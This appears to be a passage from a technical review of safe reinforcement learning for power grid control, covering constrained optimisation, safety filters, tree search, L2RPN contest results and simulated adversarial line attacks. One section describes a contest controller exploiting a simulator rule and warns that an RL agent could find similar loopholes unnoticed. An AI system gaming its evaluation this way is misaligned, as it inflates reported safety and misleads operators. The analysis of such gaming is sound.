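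Extreme value theory assumes that the losses are independent samples. The threshold also has to be high enough for the curve to fit but low enough to leave sufficient data. Pérez Mendoza and Godin choose the threshold with an automated statistical test and use the observed losses instead if no threshold passes. The mean of the tail also has to be finite, which requires ξ to be below 1. In the invented blackout record described earlier, where a tenfold increase in size makes blackouts ten times rarer, ξ would be 1 if the pattern continued forever. In a real grid, total demand limits the size of a blackout, so the pattern would have to stop holding at some size beyond the data.

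In a power grid, the assumption most likely to fail is that the distribution of catastrophic losses can be inferred from moderate ones. Policy A is an extreme example, since 99% of its outcomes are identical and contain no information about the rest. Real grids may have a similar gap between small and large losses, since medium-sized blackouts were unusual in the simulations by Titz and colleagues. Catastrophic losses can also have a different cause from moderate ones. A curve fitted to losses from overloaded lines would have been irrelevant to the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which was caused by rising voltage.

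## Constraints, safety filters and simulation before acting

The methods described so far try to train the controller to be cautious, so they protect the system only to the extent that this caution generalizes to new emergencies. Designers can also constrain the controller from outside, by capping violations during training or by simulating each action before the controller takes it.

### Budgets for violations

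In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for every overloaded line. The controller has to maximise its expected total reward J_R while keeping its expected total cost J_C within a budget d. Algorithms usually combine the two in one objective, called the Lagrangian:

max over policies π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d) ]

Here λ is the penalty per unit of cost. If a policy exceeds the budget, the inner minimization raises λ without limit, so that policy cannot be optimal. If the policy stays within the budget, the minimum is at λ = 0 and only the reward counts. In practice, the algorithm raises λ a little when recent episodes exceed the budget and lowers it when they do not. The designer chooses an acceptable cost instead of guessing the right penalty.

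However, the budget applies to the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy with a cost of zero in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. The algorithm adjusts λ as it would for a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode. A disaster with a cost of 100,000 that happens once in 10,000 episodes also adds only 10 to the average.

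Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated robots that steer around hazards, with a safety penalty limit of 25 per episode. The average penalty in the worst 10% of episodes ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most policies exceeded the limit even on average across all episodes. One algorithm averaged 19, within the limit, but it averaged 139 in its worst 10% of episodes and earned only about a tenth of the best reward.

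On the navigation tasks, tightening the constraints, including some on the worst 10% of episodes, reduced the reward towards zero and still left the worst episodes far over budget. On two tasks where robots had to run within a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget and kept the reward high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the running robots often produced episodes that were both safe and rewarding, which the navigating robots rarely did. If so, a constraint may achieve little on a grid with no spare capacity.

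Marchesini and colleagues apply constraints to power grids. In one version, the controller incurs a cost whenever generation falls short of demand or part of the grid becomes disconnected, and the limit on the average cost is zero. Costs cannot be negative, so a single violation puts the average over the limit, however many other episodes are safe. But the algorithm still cannot account for a disaster that never occurs in training. In their tests, controllers trained with constraints also performed poorly and still exceeded their limits, as the next section explains.

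### Checking an action before taking it

A safety filter leaves the policy unchanged and checks its decisions during operation. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) divides a filter into a monitor that judges proposed actions, a rule for intervening and a fallback policy. On a power grid, these could work as follows:

1. The policy proposes the action with the highest Q-value.
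2. A model of the grid predicts the flow on every line after that action.
3. The model repeats the prediction for each contingency on the operator's list, with the lost component out of service.
4. If all flows stay within their limits, the controller takes the action. If not, the filter rejects it and checks another, such as the policy's next choice.
5. If no action passes, the fallback takes over. It might shed load or alert a human operator.

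Suppose the line at 108% of its limit in the first section is one of three lines that bring 180 MW into a city. Each has a limit of 100 MW. Line A carries 108 MW, and B and C carry 36 MW each. The Q-values are still 90 for regrouping the substation, 85 for redispatch and 30 for doing nothing. Redispatch would raise the output of a power station in the city by 60 MW and lower that of a distant one by the same amount.

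| Action | Q-value | Flows on A, B and C (MW) | Highest flow after losing one line (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regroup | 90 | 90, 45, 45 | 120 | Rejected |
| Redispatch | 85 | 72, 24, 24 | 90 | Accepted |
| Do nothing | 30 | 108, 36, 36 | 135 | Rejected |

Regrouping clears the overload, so it would pass a check of present flows alone. But if B trips, two-thirds of its flow moves to A, which then carries 90 + 2/3 × 45 = 120 MW. The filter therefore rejects regrouping and checks redispatch. If B trips after the redispatch, A picks up three-quarters of B's flow and carries 72 + 3/4 × 24 = 90 MW, which is within the limit.

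Redispatching enough power to survive the loss of any one line costs more than clearing the present overload, because it takes about 47 MW instead of about 13 MW.

The Q-values in this example could be accurate, since regrouping may well have the higher average reward if B trips once in ten years. The filter still rejects regrouping because it gives every listed outage full weight, however unlikely the outage is. The designer has to anticipate the outage but, unlike with the κ-operator and importance sampling, does not have to estimate its probability.

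### A filter tested on simulated grids

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) combines a filter with a two-level controller. A learned upper level chooses a change to the grid's topology, and a fixed lower level simulates the result one step ahead and blocks the action if any line would exceed its limit. According to the appendix, the cutoff was 98% of the limit, the controller did nothing when an action was blocked, and the upper level could only disconnect a single line or do nothing. The main text instead gives a cutoff of 100% and describes a search for the closest safe replacement.

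This filter is simpler than the one in the example because it does not check what would happen after a further outage. The stress test instead forced a line out of service on a 14-substation grid and ran for up to 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. The results are averages over 20 episodes:

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned policy | 50 | 121% | 0 |
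| Learned policy with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The filter more than tripled the ordinary policy's survival time, but the lines still reached 114% of their limits on average. If the filter replaces a blocked action with no action, an overload caused by the outage continues, so doing nothing is a poor fallback when the grid is already overloaded.

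The two-level policy triggered the filter about five times in 20 episodes, so it survived at least 15 of them without help. Most of its advantage over the ordinary policy must therefore come from its choice of actions. Testing the two-level policy without a filter would have settled this, but the stress test did not include that case.

Malik also moved the controllers to a larger grid without retraining them. All four versions survived all 200 steps, including the ordinary policy with no filter. Adding the filter to the two-level policy lowered its peak loading from 98% to 87%, but the ordinary policy peaked at 88% without it. The test was too easy to make any version fail, so it does not support Malik's conclusion that neither the two-level design nor the filter is enough by itself.

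### Acting only when lines are heavily loaded

Most learned grid controllers have a simpler safeguard, an activation threshold. The controller does nothing until the busiest line passes a set share of its limit. In the designs that van der Sar and colleagues surveyed, the threshold ranged from 60% to 100% and averaged 93%.

The rule prevents needless switching, and the controller no longer has to learn when to leave the grid alone. On a 14-substation grid, Marchesini and colleagues found that a 95% threshold raised one common algorithm's survival rate from 74% to 99% and another's from 7% to 86%.

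A lower threshold might seem safer because the controller acts earlier. Van der Sar and colleagues found the opposite when they used the same threshold in training and testing:

| Threshold | Survival rate without attacks | Survival rate with line attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 68% | 3.7% |
| 95% | 87% | 5.7% |
| 99% | 97% | 7.0% |

Acting early helps only if the actions are good, and these controllers took many poor ones early. The figures with attacks come from controllers that trained under attack and never completed an episode, so these figures provide little evidence about the best threshold for a controller that copes well with outages.

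A threshold based on present flows also ignores N-1 security. In the three-line example, regrouping leaves the busiest line at 90% of its limit. A controller with a 95% threshold would then do nothing, although losing line B or C would overload line A. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) notes that the check for a safe state could include an N-1 analysis. The controller would then act whenever a listed outage would cause an overload.

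### Looking further ahead

The simplest look-ahead controller needs no learning. It simulates every available action for one step and takes the one with the lowest peak line loading. Van der Sar and colleagues tested such a controller against a standard RL controller. Without attacks, the look-ahead controller completed every episode, whereas the RL controller survived 87% of the steps. It took about 370 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 milliseconds for the RL controller. When lines were attacked, the look-ahead controller survived only 9% of the steps, which was still better than RL.

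Simulating one step ahead is often not enough, because an action can relieve a line now but leave the grid poorly prepared for the evening peak. Dorfer and colleagues therefore built a controller that uses tree search, based on the game-playing program AlphaZero. From the current state, it simulates an action and runs the grid forward until a line again exceeds 98% of its limit. It then tries further actions from that point, using a neural network to choose which to try first. The search stops when it has found enough action sequences that return the grid to a period of safe operation, or when it has run the maximum number of simulations. The controller then takes the action that keeps the simulated grid operating longest.

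The planning simulator contains only forecasts of demand, generation and weather, so the search does not account for sudden outages. Including them makes the search tree grow very quickly. With ten candidate actions at each of three steps, there are 1,000 sequences to examine. If any one of 20 lines might also fail at each step, there are about 9.3 million. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) limits the CVaR of a plan's cost instead of its average, but this still depends on the search sampling the disaster.

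Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller has no learned rule and simulates each shortlisted action for only two steps, or ten minutes. It uses the line-outage formula to prepare for scheduled outages but leaves random ones out of the simulation. If no action improves on doing nothing and the lines are too heavily loaded, it goes through a list of fallbacks and takes the first that keeps the simulated grid running. It completed 189 of 208 test scenarios, although it exploited a competition rule that let it prevent some attacks.

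### Where filters break

**Wrong or outdated models.** A filter can reject a harmful action only if its model predicts the harm. Suppose line C in the example has tripped, but the model still has it in service. The filter approves the redispatch as before, even though A now carries 90 MW, B carries 30 MW, and losing B would put all 120 MW on A. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, lists recent measurements with justified error bounds among a filter's requirements. It also warns that small tracking errors, the gaps between a machine's planned and actual path, do not prove that the machine's model is valid. Similarly, a grid model that leaves out voltage may work well on many days but would have missed the cause of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

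*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* proposes a safety filter that intervenes more strongly when the learned policy has low confidence in its action. This relies on the policy having low confidence in the same situations where the filter's model is wrong. If the policy chose a wrong action with high confidence, the filter would not intervene more strongly.

**Outages missing from the list.** An N-1 list covers only single outages, so it leaves out a storm that brings down two lines, and adding pairs takes a lot of computing time. The one-step controller that van der Sar and colleagues tested had 133 actions to simulate, which works out at about 2.8 milliseconds each. At that speed, checking one action against 1,000 single outages would take about three seconds. Checking it against all 499,500 pairs would take about 23 minutes, and the grid needs a decision every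 five minutes. A real grid of that size would also take longer to simulate than the 14-substation test grid. The line-outage formula can narrow the list quickly, but it can't detect problems that the simplified physics behind it leaves out.

A power grid cannot stop and wait the way a self-driving car can usually brake. After a serious outage, every available action may leave some line overloaded. Predictive safety filters are designed to keep the system out of this position. According to *Physical AI*, such a filter approves an action only if it can also find a backup plan that keeps the system within every limit until it reaches a known safe state. If the next proposed action fails this check, the controller follows the backup plan it already has. The safety guarantee holds as long as the model is right, and an outage that the plan did not allow for can make the plan useless.

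These filters also differ in how much they interfere with the policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the states in which each leaves the policy's action unchanged. On a grid, unnecessary intervention can add redispatch costs.

The redispatch in the example assumed that the city's power station could add 60 MW in one step. If it can add only 10 MW per step, the change takes half an hour, and a filter that simulates ten minutes ahead would detect the overload too late to prevent it. Malik acknowledges a similar weakness in one-step checks, which can miss overloads that take longer to spread. A longer simulation would help, but it needs more computing time and depends more on the forecast.

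### How much of the safety comes from learning

The one-step controller's perfect record without attacks suggests that simulation can matter more than learning. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) report a similar result for tree search. Without learned guidance, it survived 7,220 of 8,064 steps at its best, compared with 7,250 with a learned policy. They ask whether the intelligence in grid control lies more in search and physics-based rules than in the learned policy.

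Malik's results are more mixed. In ordinary conditions on the 14-substation grid, random actions with the filter lasted 102 steps on average, the learned policy alone 164, and the learned policy with the filter 188. With the filter in place, using learned instead of random actions therefore added 86 steps, while the filter added only 23 to the learned policy. After a forced outage, the filter added 108 steps. The filter made the larger difference when conditions moved away from those of ordinary training, as they would in a rare event.

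Learning still has a clear advantage in speed. A trained policy can pick a few promising actions in milliseconds, which leaves time to check each one against a longer list of outages. A mistake by the policy then does less harm, provided that the shortlist contains at least one safe action. In an emergency unlike anything in training, the shortlist may contain none, and a filter that checks only the shortlist cannot find a safe action the policy left out.

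## Line outages on simulated transmission grids

Most of the evidence on learned grid controllers comes from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of contests that RTE started in 2019, and from research that uses the same simulator, Grid2Op. Ordinary RL can do well on a grid of 14 substations but does badly on grids of 36 or 118. Controllers that handle the larger grids rely heavily on fixed rules, simulation or conventional optimisation, and one of the leading entries in 2026 had no learned part.

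### What the simulator includes

After each five-minute step, the simulator recalculates the flow on every line and advances a timer for each overloaded line. In the 2026 contest, a line trips if it stays overloaded for more than three consecutive steps, or immediately if it carries more than twice its limit. A cascade can therefore develop over an hour or within a single step.

Lines also go out of service for reasons unrelated to load. Maintenance follows a schedule that the controller can see. Unannounced outages come from a program that the organisers call the opponent, which picks lines at random or by a fixed rule. The next section covers opponents that learn where to attack. According to Krame Kadurha and colleagues, the 2026 opponent could attack 22 of the grid's 186 lines, spread over three regions. Within a region, it was four times as likely to target the busiest of these lines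 as the least busy. Attacks lasted two hours on average and were scheduled about every 32 hours in each region.

That is about five scheduled attacks per region per week, so these outages are not rare, and a controller can be trained on thousands of them. The contests mainly test how well it handles frequent outages of single lines, sometimes in two or three regions at once.

Van der Sar and colleagues point out that the simulator also controls voltage and balances generation and demand automatically. A controller is therefore not trained on the kind of voltage problem that brought down the Spanish grid.

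Researchers mostly report the survival rate, but the contests also count costs. The 2026 score was:

score = 0.8 × operating score + 0.2 × low-carbon score

Both parts run from −100 to 100. The operating score falls with energy losses, the cost of redispatch and storage, and the cost of any blackout. Immediate collapse scores −100 and doing nothing scores 0. A controller that only reconnects lines scores 80 on an imaginary grid where overloads never trip anything. The low-carbon score rises with the share of available renewable energy that the grid uses.

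### Which methods won from 2019 to 2023

| Contest | Substations | New difficulty | Winning method | Leading entries without learned control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Topology actions only | Two deep RL entries | None known |
| Early 2020 | 36 | Scheduled maintenance | RL with a neural network shaped like the grid | None known |
| Late 2020 | 36 and 118 | Line attacks on the smaller grid, more renewables on the larger | Evolution strategy, with simulation choosing among its proposals | Second place on the larger grid |
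| 2021 | 36 | Alarms to a human operator | Rules, a neural network and emergency redispatch | Second place |
| 2022 | 118 | Far less fossil generation | Tree search with a neural network, plus redispatch | Second and third place |
| 2023 | 118 | Three zones, alerts about dangerous outages | Imitation, then RL, plus conventional optimisation | None known |

*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that RL entries performed best in the first contest. However, only one of the winning entries, from 2019, acted without first simulating its actions. The others used a trained network to suggest actions and a simulator to check them.

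Entries without learned control did well on the larger grids. The 2021 runner-up simulated 208 topology actions whenever the grid was in danger and chose the one that gave the lowest peak loading. It used a neural network only to help decide when to raise an alarm. The team that came second in 2022 tried RL but could not get it to outperform the team's own search method. The third-placed team picked 1,000 line-switching actions at random, combined them with redispatch and chose the combination that most reduced the load on the busiest line.

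Both leading entries in 2023 used a slow search to find good actions, then trained a network to copy them (imitation learning). They improved the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They used conventional optimisation to calculate the redispatch.

The sources disagree about which entry won. Van der Sar and colleagues put the company La Javaness first, but Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) reports that Artelys came first on the final test scenarios, with 64.96 points against 64.11. Artelys led because of its score for warning of outages that its controller could not handle. The published scores are consistent with weights of 25% for these warnings, 60% for operation and 15% for renewable energy. Without the warning score, and with the other two weighted in the same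 proportion, the next entry would have won by about 69 points to 66.

Artelys also tested its controller on a more detailed simulator that the contestants had not seen. Its score, excluding alerts, fell from 66.2 to 61.7, then rose to 63.3 after retraining. The drop is modest, but both simulators modeled the same grid.

According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023), even the best controllers at that time failed in more than 30% of the contest's test scenarios.

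### Standard RL on larger grids

Contest entries differ in so many ways that their rankings cannot show which part of a design matters. With RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues tested common algorithms on the same grids with the same rewards, in episodes of 28 days. They also tested an idle rule and a recovery rule, both taken from operators' practice. The idle rule is the 95% activation threshold from the previous section. Under the recovery rule, the controller also uses the quiet periods below that threshold to restore the original layout, one substation at a time.

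The survival rates for PPO with topology actions were:

| Grid | Disturbances | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | Maintenance | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations | Maintenance and unannounced outages | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations | Maintenance | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations | Maintenance and unannounced outages | 4% | 18% | 28% |

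On 36 substations, the best of these results is about eight days of operation out of 28. PPO did almost as badly on 118 substations without unannounced outages, so a larger grid alone could account for most of the fall from 74% to 6%. With the recovery rule, PPO kept the grid running longer on the version with outages, but the two versions are not strictly comparable because that one also had batteries and fewer points of demand.

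Limited training may explain part of the failure, because Marchesini and colleagues stopped each run after 48 hours. The versions with rules completed considerably fewer training steps in that time but still usually did better.

These controllers also had very few actions to choose from. The researchers ranked topology actions by how long the grid survived with each under normal conditions, then kept the top 50. The full list for the 36-substation grid has 66,978 actions. An action that helps only after one particular outage could easily rank too low to be kept.

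Even on a grid with 14 substations, controllers trained with constraints kept the grid running for less time than ordinary PPO did, and their overloads were more severe. Their training used a version of PPO with the adjustable penalty from the previous section. One task had the zero limit on unmet demand and splitting described there, and another limited line overloads. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the problem harder to optimise.

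One plausible reason is that an untrained controller soon loses part of the grid, which violates the first constraint and ends the episode. The rising penalty can then outweigh the reward before the controller learns to keep the grid connected.

### Splitting control among regions

Real transmission grids usually have several control centres, each responsible for one region. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) gives each region its own learning agent. The agents share one reward and can learn from information about the whole grid, but each acts only on its own substations.

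In tests on a 14-substation grid using two years of data, the regional version of PPO had a survival rate of 79%, compared with 38% for a single PPO controller that observed everything and 18% for doing nothing. The single controller had done better in RL2Grid, perhaps because it had only 50 preselected actions there.

The idle rule, which had been very useful in RL2Grid, now reduced survival to about 20%. According to the researchers, this happened because the agents have to learn sequences of actions that work across regions, and the rule gives them fewer chances to practise.

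The constrained versions failed again. Under the constraint on unmet demand and splitting, the single controller survived 4% of the time and the regional agents 19%, the best of these results but barely better than doing nothing. Under the constraint on overloads, the single controller survived 1% of the time and the regional agents 4%.

On 118 substations, the regional agents could not control the topology. *MARL2Grid-TR* gives four reasons:

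- Useful sequences of actions are extremely rare among the possible ones.
- An action that relieves one region often overloads a distant line in another.
- Agents that see only their own region cannot easily tell which action caused a later overload elsewhere.
- Early mistakes often leave the grid in a state from which it cannot recover.

Dividing the grid does not solve the first problem. One of the eleven regional agents had 65,706 actions, although it controlled only five substations.

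Redispatch was easier to learn because the number of settings grows only in proportion to the number of generators and batteries. On a grid of 118 substations with maintenance and unannounced outages, the regional agents survived 58% of each test week. A single PPO controller reached 67%, but it needed about 10 million training steps and was behind the regional agents after 3 million. A controller that did nothing lasted 29% of the week, and one that only reconnected lines lasted 34%.

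Survival rates from different studies are hard to compare because the episodes have different lengths. In RL2Grid, PPO with redispatch survived 25% of a 28-day episode, or seven days, on a similar 118-substation grid. That is longer than 67% of a one-week episode, which is less than five days.

### Several lines out at once

*Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Peter and Korkali (2024), was an early proof of concept that went beyond the N-1 rule. They tested every combination of one to five initial line failures on a 14-substation grid. They also raised the load by 25% and added an opponent that could disconnect lines at every step. Their controller had two PPO policies, one for ordinary conditions and one that took over when a line's loading passed a threshold.

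With one initial failure, the average survival figure was 95.1 with the controller and 70.2 without it. With five failures, the figures were 99.1 and 0.9.

The controller did better when the grid lost five lines than when it lost one, which is odd. The grid has only 20 lines, so removing five will often cut off a substation, and the controller can fix that only by reconnecting a line in time. Peter and Korkali attribute the steady performance to the controller adjusting to the initial outages. But they compared it only with having no controller, so the test does not show whether simply reconnecting lines would have done as well.

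### Tree search on 14 substations

Zetto and colleagues, whose tree search with little or no learned guidance appeared in the previous section, report the highest survival rate on the 14-substation grid in a direct comparison with PPO's best version. Their best controller survived 7,937 of 8,064 steps (98.43%), compared with 91.80% for the best PPO controller, which combined PPO with several useful rules, and 10.5% for doing nothing. The results for the two leading controllers are averages of the peak performance in four training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

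The paper describes no maintenance, random outages or attacks in this test. The controller had to deal with changing demand and generation, and with any lines that tripped from overload. Its 98.43% result is impressive under those conditions, but does not show how well it would handle sudden outages.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from tree search. With its original reward, which penalised heavy loading and disconnected lines, tree search had a survival rate of 92.83%, only about one percentage point higher than PPO's. The rate rose to 98.43% after the researchers replaced that reward with 1 for every step in operation and 0 for failure. They do not report PPO's result with the same reward. Van der Sar and colleagues had earlier compared six rewards and found that the choice made little difference to PPO in tests without attacks, which suggests that PPO would have gained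 less.

The tree-search controller also took about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for PPO.

In another experiment, more relevant to rare events, Zetto and colleagues compared a list of 203 topology actions, which left out only duplicates, with shorter lists of 142 and 82. The full list gave the fastest and most stable learning. They think the shorter lists lacked unusual layouts that are needed when the grid is extremely congested. The 82-action list came from a method meant to prepare for single outages, so even a list designed for contingencies can be too short.

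### A contest entry with no learned rule

Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller, from November 2026, is the strongest evidence so far for doing without learning. They entered it in the L2RPN contest of AI4RealNet, which used a grid with 118 substations, 62 generators, scheduled outages and the opponent described above. In each cycle, the controller works roughly as follows:

1. If a scheduled outage is less than an hour away, it simulates that outage now. If the result is dangerous, it looks for a layout that prepares the grid, starting with any that survived the same outage in past simulations.
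2. If the forecast shows no heavy loading, it disconnects one preselected line in each region. This step exploits the contest's attack rule.
3. While every line is below 90% of its limit, it gradually undoes earlier redispatch and lets renewable generators produce more.
4. Above 90%, it considers adjusting generation. If the forecast peak reaches 130%, it searches a wider set of actions, simulates each for two steps and combines the best ones from different regions.
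5. If a line remains overloaded and the chosen action would not keep the grid running for eight simulated steps, it looks for one that lasts longer.

The wider set includes 907 substation layouts from a library, other layouts that the controller builds on the spot, a few line disconnections, and changes to generators and batteries. When comparing these options, the controller gives an overload more weight as that line's timer runs out, up to four times as much.

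The controller uses convex optimisation to calculate many of the changes in generation, known as redispatch. Redispatch becomes a convex problem if the grid layout is fixed and the flow equations are simplified. A solver can then reliably find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one. Because the simplified equations are approximate, the controller checks the result in the full simulation before using it.

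The researchers ran the controller on 764 simulated weeks of their own, then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Weeks completed out of 764 |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Without the existing optimiser (OptimCVXPY) | 631 |
| Without disconnecting lines in advance | 679 |
| Without the team's own optimiser | 682 |
| Without the eight-step check | 688 |
| Without preparing for scheduled outages | 689 |
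| Doing nothing | 152 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 |
| The existing optimiser alone | 70 |

The existing optimiser was the most valuable single part, but on its own it did worse than doing nothing. In 485 of the 764 weeks, it failed because the generators could not deliver the changes it specified. It helped only when combined with simulation and the other rules.

In the final test, the controller completed 189 of 208 weeks and scored 64.39. In the earlier validation phase, it had completed only 184 weeks but scored 72.93. The team has not found the reason for this difference, but it shows that a higher contest score does not always mean fewer blackouts.

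The controller placed among the top five entries. Krame Kadurha and colleagues give the computing times of the other four, but not their names or methods, so the ranking does not show how the controller compares with learned ones.

The team tested learning in three parts of its own design. A network that proposed extra actions did not detectably improve the score. The best network for ranking actions only matched the hand-written formula. A policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before.

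Krame Kadurha and colleagues also trained models to predict whether an action would keep the grid running through outages 40 to 200 steps later. Given one action that led to survival and one that did not, the models ranked them correctly 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is disappointing for rare events, since anticipating delayed consequences is one of the main reasons to use RL. The researchers caution that the result applies to the models they tried, not to learned control in general.

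### The attack rule it exploited

If any attackable line in a region was already out of service, the simulator cancelled the opponent's attempt to attack there and removed it from the schedule. The team therefore kept one line disconnected in each region whenever the load allowed. It chose lines whose absence put little strain on the others and did not split the grid.

Over the 764 local weeks, the controller faced 62 attacks, or about one every 12 weeks. Without this step, it faced 2,378, or about three a week.

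Without the trick, 679 weeks (89%) were still completed, compared with 92% for the full version, so the trick was not the main reason for the controller's success. But failed weeks rose from 58 to 85, a large difference if the aim is to avoid blackouts. The 2,378 attacks understate the full threat, because this version still delayed reconnecting some lines when no line was overloaded.

The same rule explains why a controller that only reconnected lines did worse than one that did nothing. Reconnecting a line is normally sensible, but here it made the region open to attack again. The reconnecting controller faced 3,513 attacks, compared with 1,226 for the one that did nothing.

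Having one line out would not stop a real attacker or a storm from disabling another. Disconnecting a line gives up spare capacity, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker who could choose another line might exploit this. The controller also disconnected these lines based only on a loading threshold, without first simulating the result. The contest rewarded a step that could leave a real grid less able to survive an outage.

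People found this loophole, but an RL agent could find a similar one by trial and error, and it might go unnoticed if the only sign were a higher survival rate. Counting the attacks that happened, as this team did, makes such a loophole easier to spot.

### Learning or optimisation

Marchesini and colleagues report in *MARL2Grid-TR* that grid operators are interested in RL for the reason outlined in the first section: existing solvers struggle with the number of possible layouts, and renewable energy adds to the difficulty. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* credits the 2020 contest with revealing more flexibility in the grid than people could find themselves. Its authors wanted AI to assist operators, not replace them.

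Supporters of optimisation can answer that a controller needs only a layout that works, not the best one. Krame Kadurha and colleagues also stress that an engineer can reproduce each of their controller's decisions from the same inputs, because each comes from a fixed rule or a comparison of simulated results. If the controller rejects an action, the engineer can see which line the action would have overloaded. Moving the controller to another grid requires rebuilding the libraries of layouts but not training a new policy.

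On a grid with 118 substations, the controller made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds. At this scale, speed is less of an obstacle to this approach than proponents of learning suggest. But real transmission grids can have thousands of substations. The researchers estimate that the time to simulate one action grows with the number of substations to the power of 1.5, so a grid ten times as large would take about 32 times as long for the same number of actions. Most decisions would still take less than 25 seconds, but the slowest would take more than five minutes, which is too late to act.

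Both camps propose combining RL with optimisation. RL2Grid recommends research on this, and Krame Kadurha and colleagues suggest letting a learned model propose layouts while optimisation sets the generation and simulation checks the result. The camps disagree mainly about how much a learned proposal adds to a good library and a fast search. The contest winners up to 2023 are evidence for learning, while the 2026 experiments support search. None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would give both kinds of controller the same grid, attacks and computing time.

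Rare events also remain a problem without a learned policy. The library of 907 layouts contains only those that relieved at least one stressed state in simulation. It could lack a layout needed after an outage that those simulations never included, just as a neural network might never have encountered that layout in training. The controller can also construct new layouts on the spot, which offers some protection. It completed 706 weeks with this ability and 689 without it. But the controller tries only simple layouts, with no more than three connections moved to the second busbar, and a grid in serious trouble may need a larger change.

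## Attackers who choose where to strike

An attacker can study a grid's controller and cut the line whose loss it handles worst, whereas which lines a storm takes down doesn't depend on how the controller works. Suppose a controller can keep a 20-line grid running after the loss of any single line except one. If all lines are equally likely to fail, an outage causes a blackout 5% of the time, but an attacker who knows the weak line can cut it and cause a blackout every time.

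The attacker's choice also depends on the defence, so nobody can assign it a fixed probability in advance. If the operator strengthens the weak line, the attacker switches to another. Importance sampling and the κ-operator both require an estimate of an event's frequency, and past attacks provide one only for the defences in place at the time.

### Opponents with a fixed rule

The simplest simulated attacker follows a fixed rule. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) designed one for the late 2020 grid contest and describe it in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*. Once a day, at a random time, it disconnected one of ten lines for four hours. The chance of picking a line was proportional to its current loading divided by its own average loading. A line at 90% of its limit that averages 60% was therefore 1.5 times as likely to be disconnected as a line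 at its average loading.

They ran four leading entries, from this contest and an earlier one without attacks, under both sets of conditions:

| Controller | Contest it came from | Score without attacks | Score with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | With attacks | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| binbinchen | With attacks | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| lujixiang | With attacks | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| zenghsh3 | Without attacks | 58.2 | 19.1 |
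| Only reconnecting lines | None | 25.8 | 10.8 |

The controllers from the contest with attacks kept between 61% and 86% of their scores, while the only entry from the earlier contest kept 33%. This suggests that training under attack helps, but with a single entry for comparison, the difference could be due to that entry's design.

Omnes and colleagues also checked whether the controllers prepared for attacks or only responded to them. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines before the controller could react, and gave most of the weight to the most dangerous losses. The controller rl_agnet was clearly the best prepared. Losing any of the ten lines was less likely to cause an overload under rl_agnet than under the controller that only reconnected lines. The other two entries from the contest with attacks were hardly better prepared than that simple controller, so their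 high scores probably came from responding quickly. In a tightly coupled system, there may be no time for such responses.

A controller can also adapt to the opponent's rule instead of becoming more robust, as the 2026 contest entry did by keeping lines disconnected to cancel attacks.

### An adversary that learns

Omnes and colleagues did not train an opponent, because they would have needed reliable and varied controllers to train it against. Pan and colleagues trained one in 2021, in what they believe was the first study to show how fragile learned grid controllers are. Their adversary was an RL policy whose reward was the negative of the controller's. It could disconnect a line every 50 steps, or about every four hours.

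The targets included the KAIST controller, which won the first contest of 2020, and the PARL controller, which won the second. Each episode lasted up to 864 steps, or three days. The average numbers of steps survived were:

| Controller and grid | No attacks | Random attacks | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 14 substations | 813 | 343 | 160 |
| KAIST, 36 substations | 738 | 55 | 35 |
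| PARL, 36 substations | 864 | 104 | 7 |

On the larger grid, the KAIST controller did almost as badly under random attacks as under the learned adversary, so its main weakness was that it could not cope with sudden outages at all. Which line was attacked mattered much more for the PARL controller. It had won a contest with one attack a day, but in this test attacks could come nearly six times as often.

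A real attacker might have no access to the controller. To test how much protection this gives, Pan and colleagues trained adversaries against one controller and tried them on others. An adversary trained against the KAIST controller cut the survival of another contest entry, the Nanyang controller, from 451 steps to 98. An adversary trained against the Nanyang controller itself cut its survival only to 186 steps. Training against a weak controller produced a weaker adversary, which the KAIST controller survived for 444 steps.

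According to Pan and colleagues, the attacks transferred to other controllers because the adversary had learned which lines were critical to the grid, not just the quirks of one controller. Keeping a controller's code secret is therefore not enough to protect it. Defenders can also use this transfer to test a new controller against an adversary trained on an old one.

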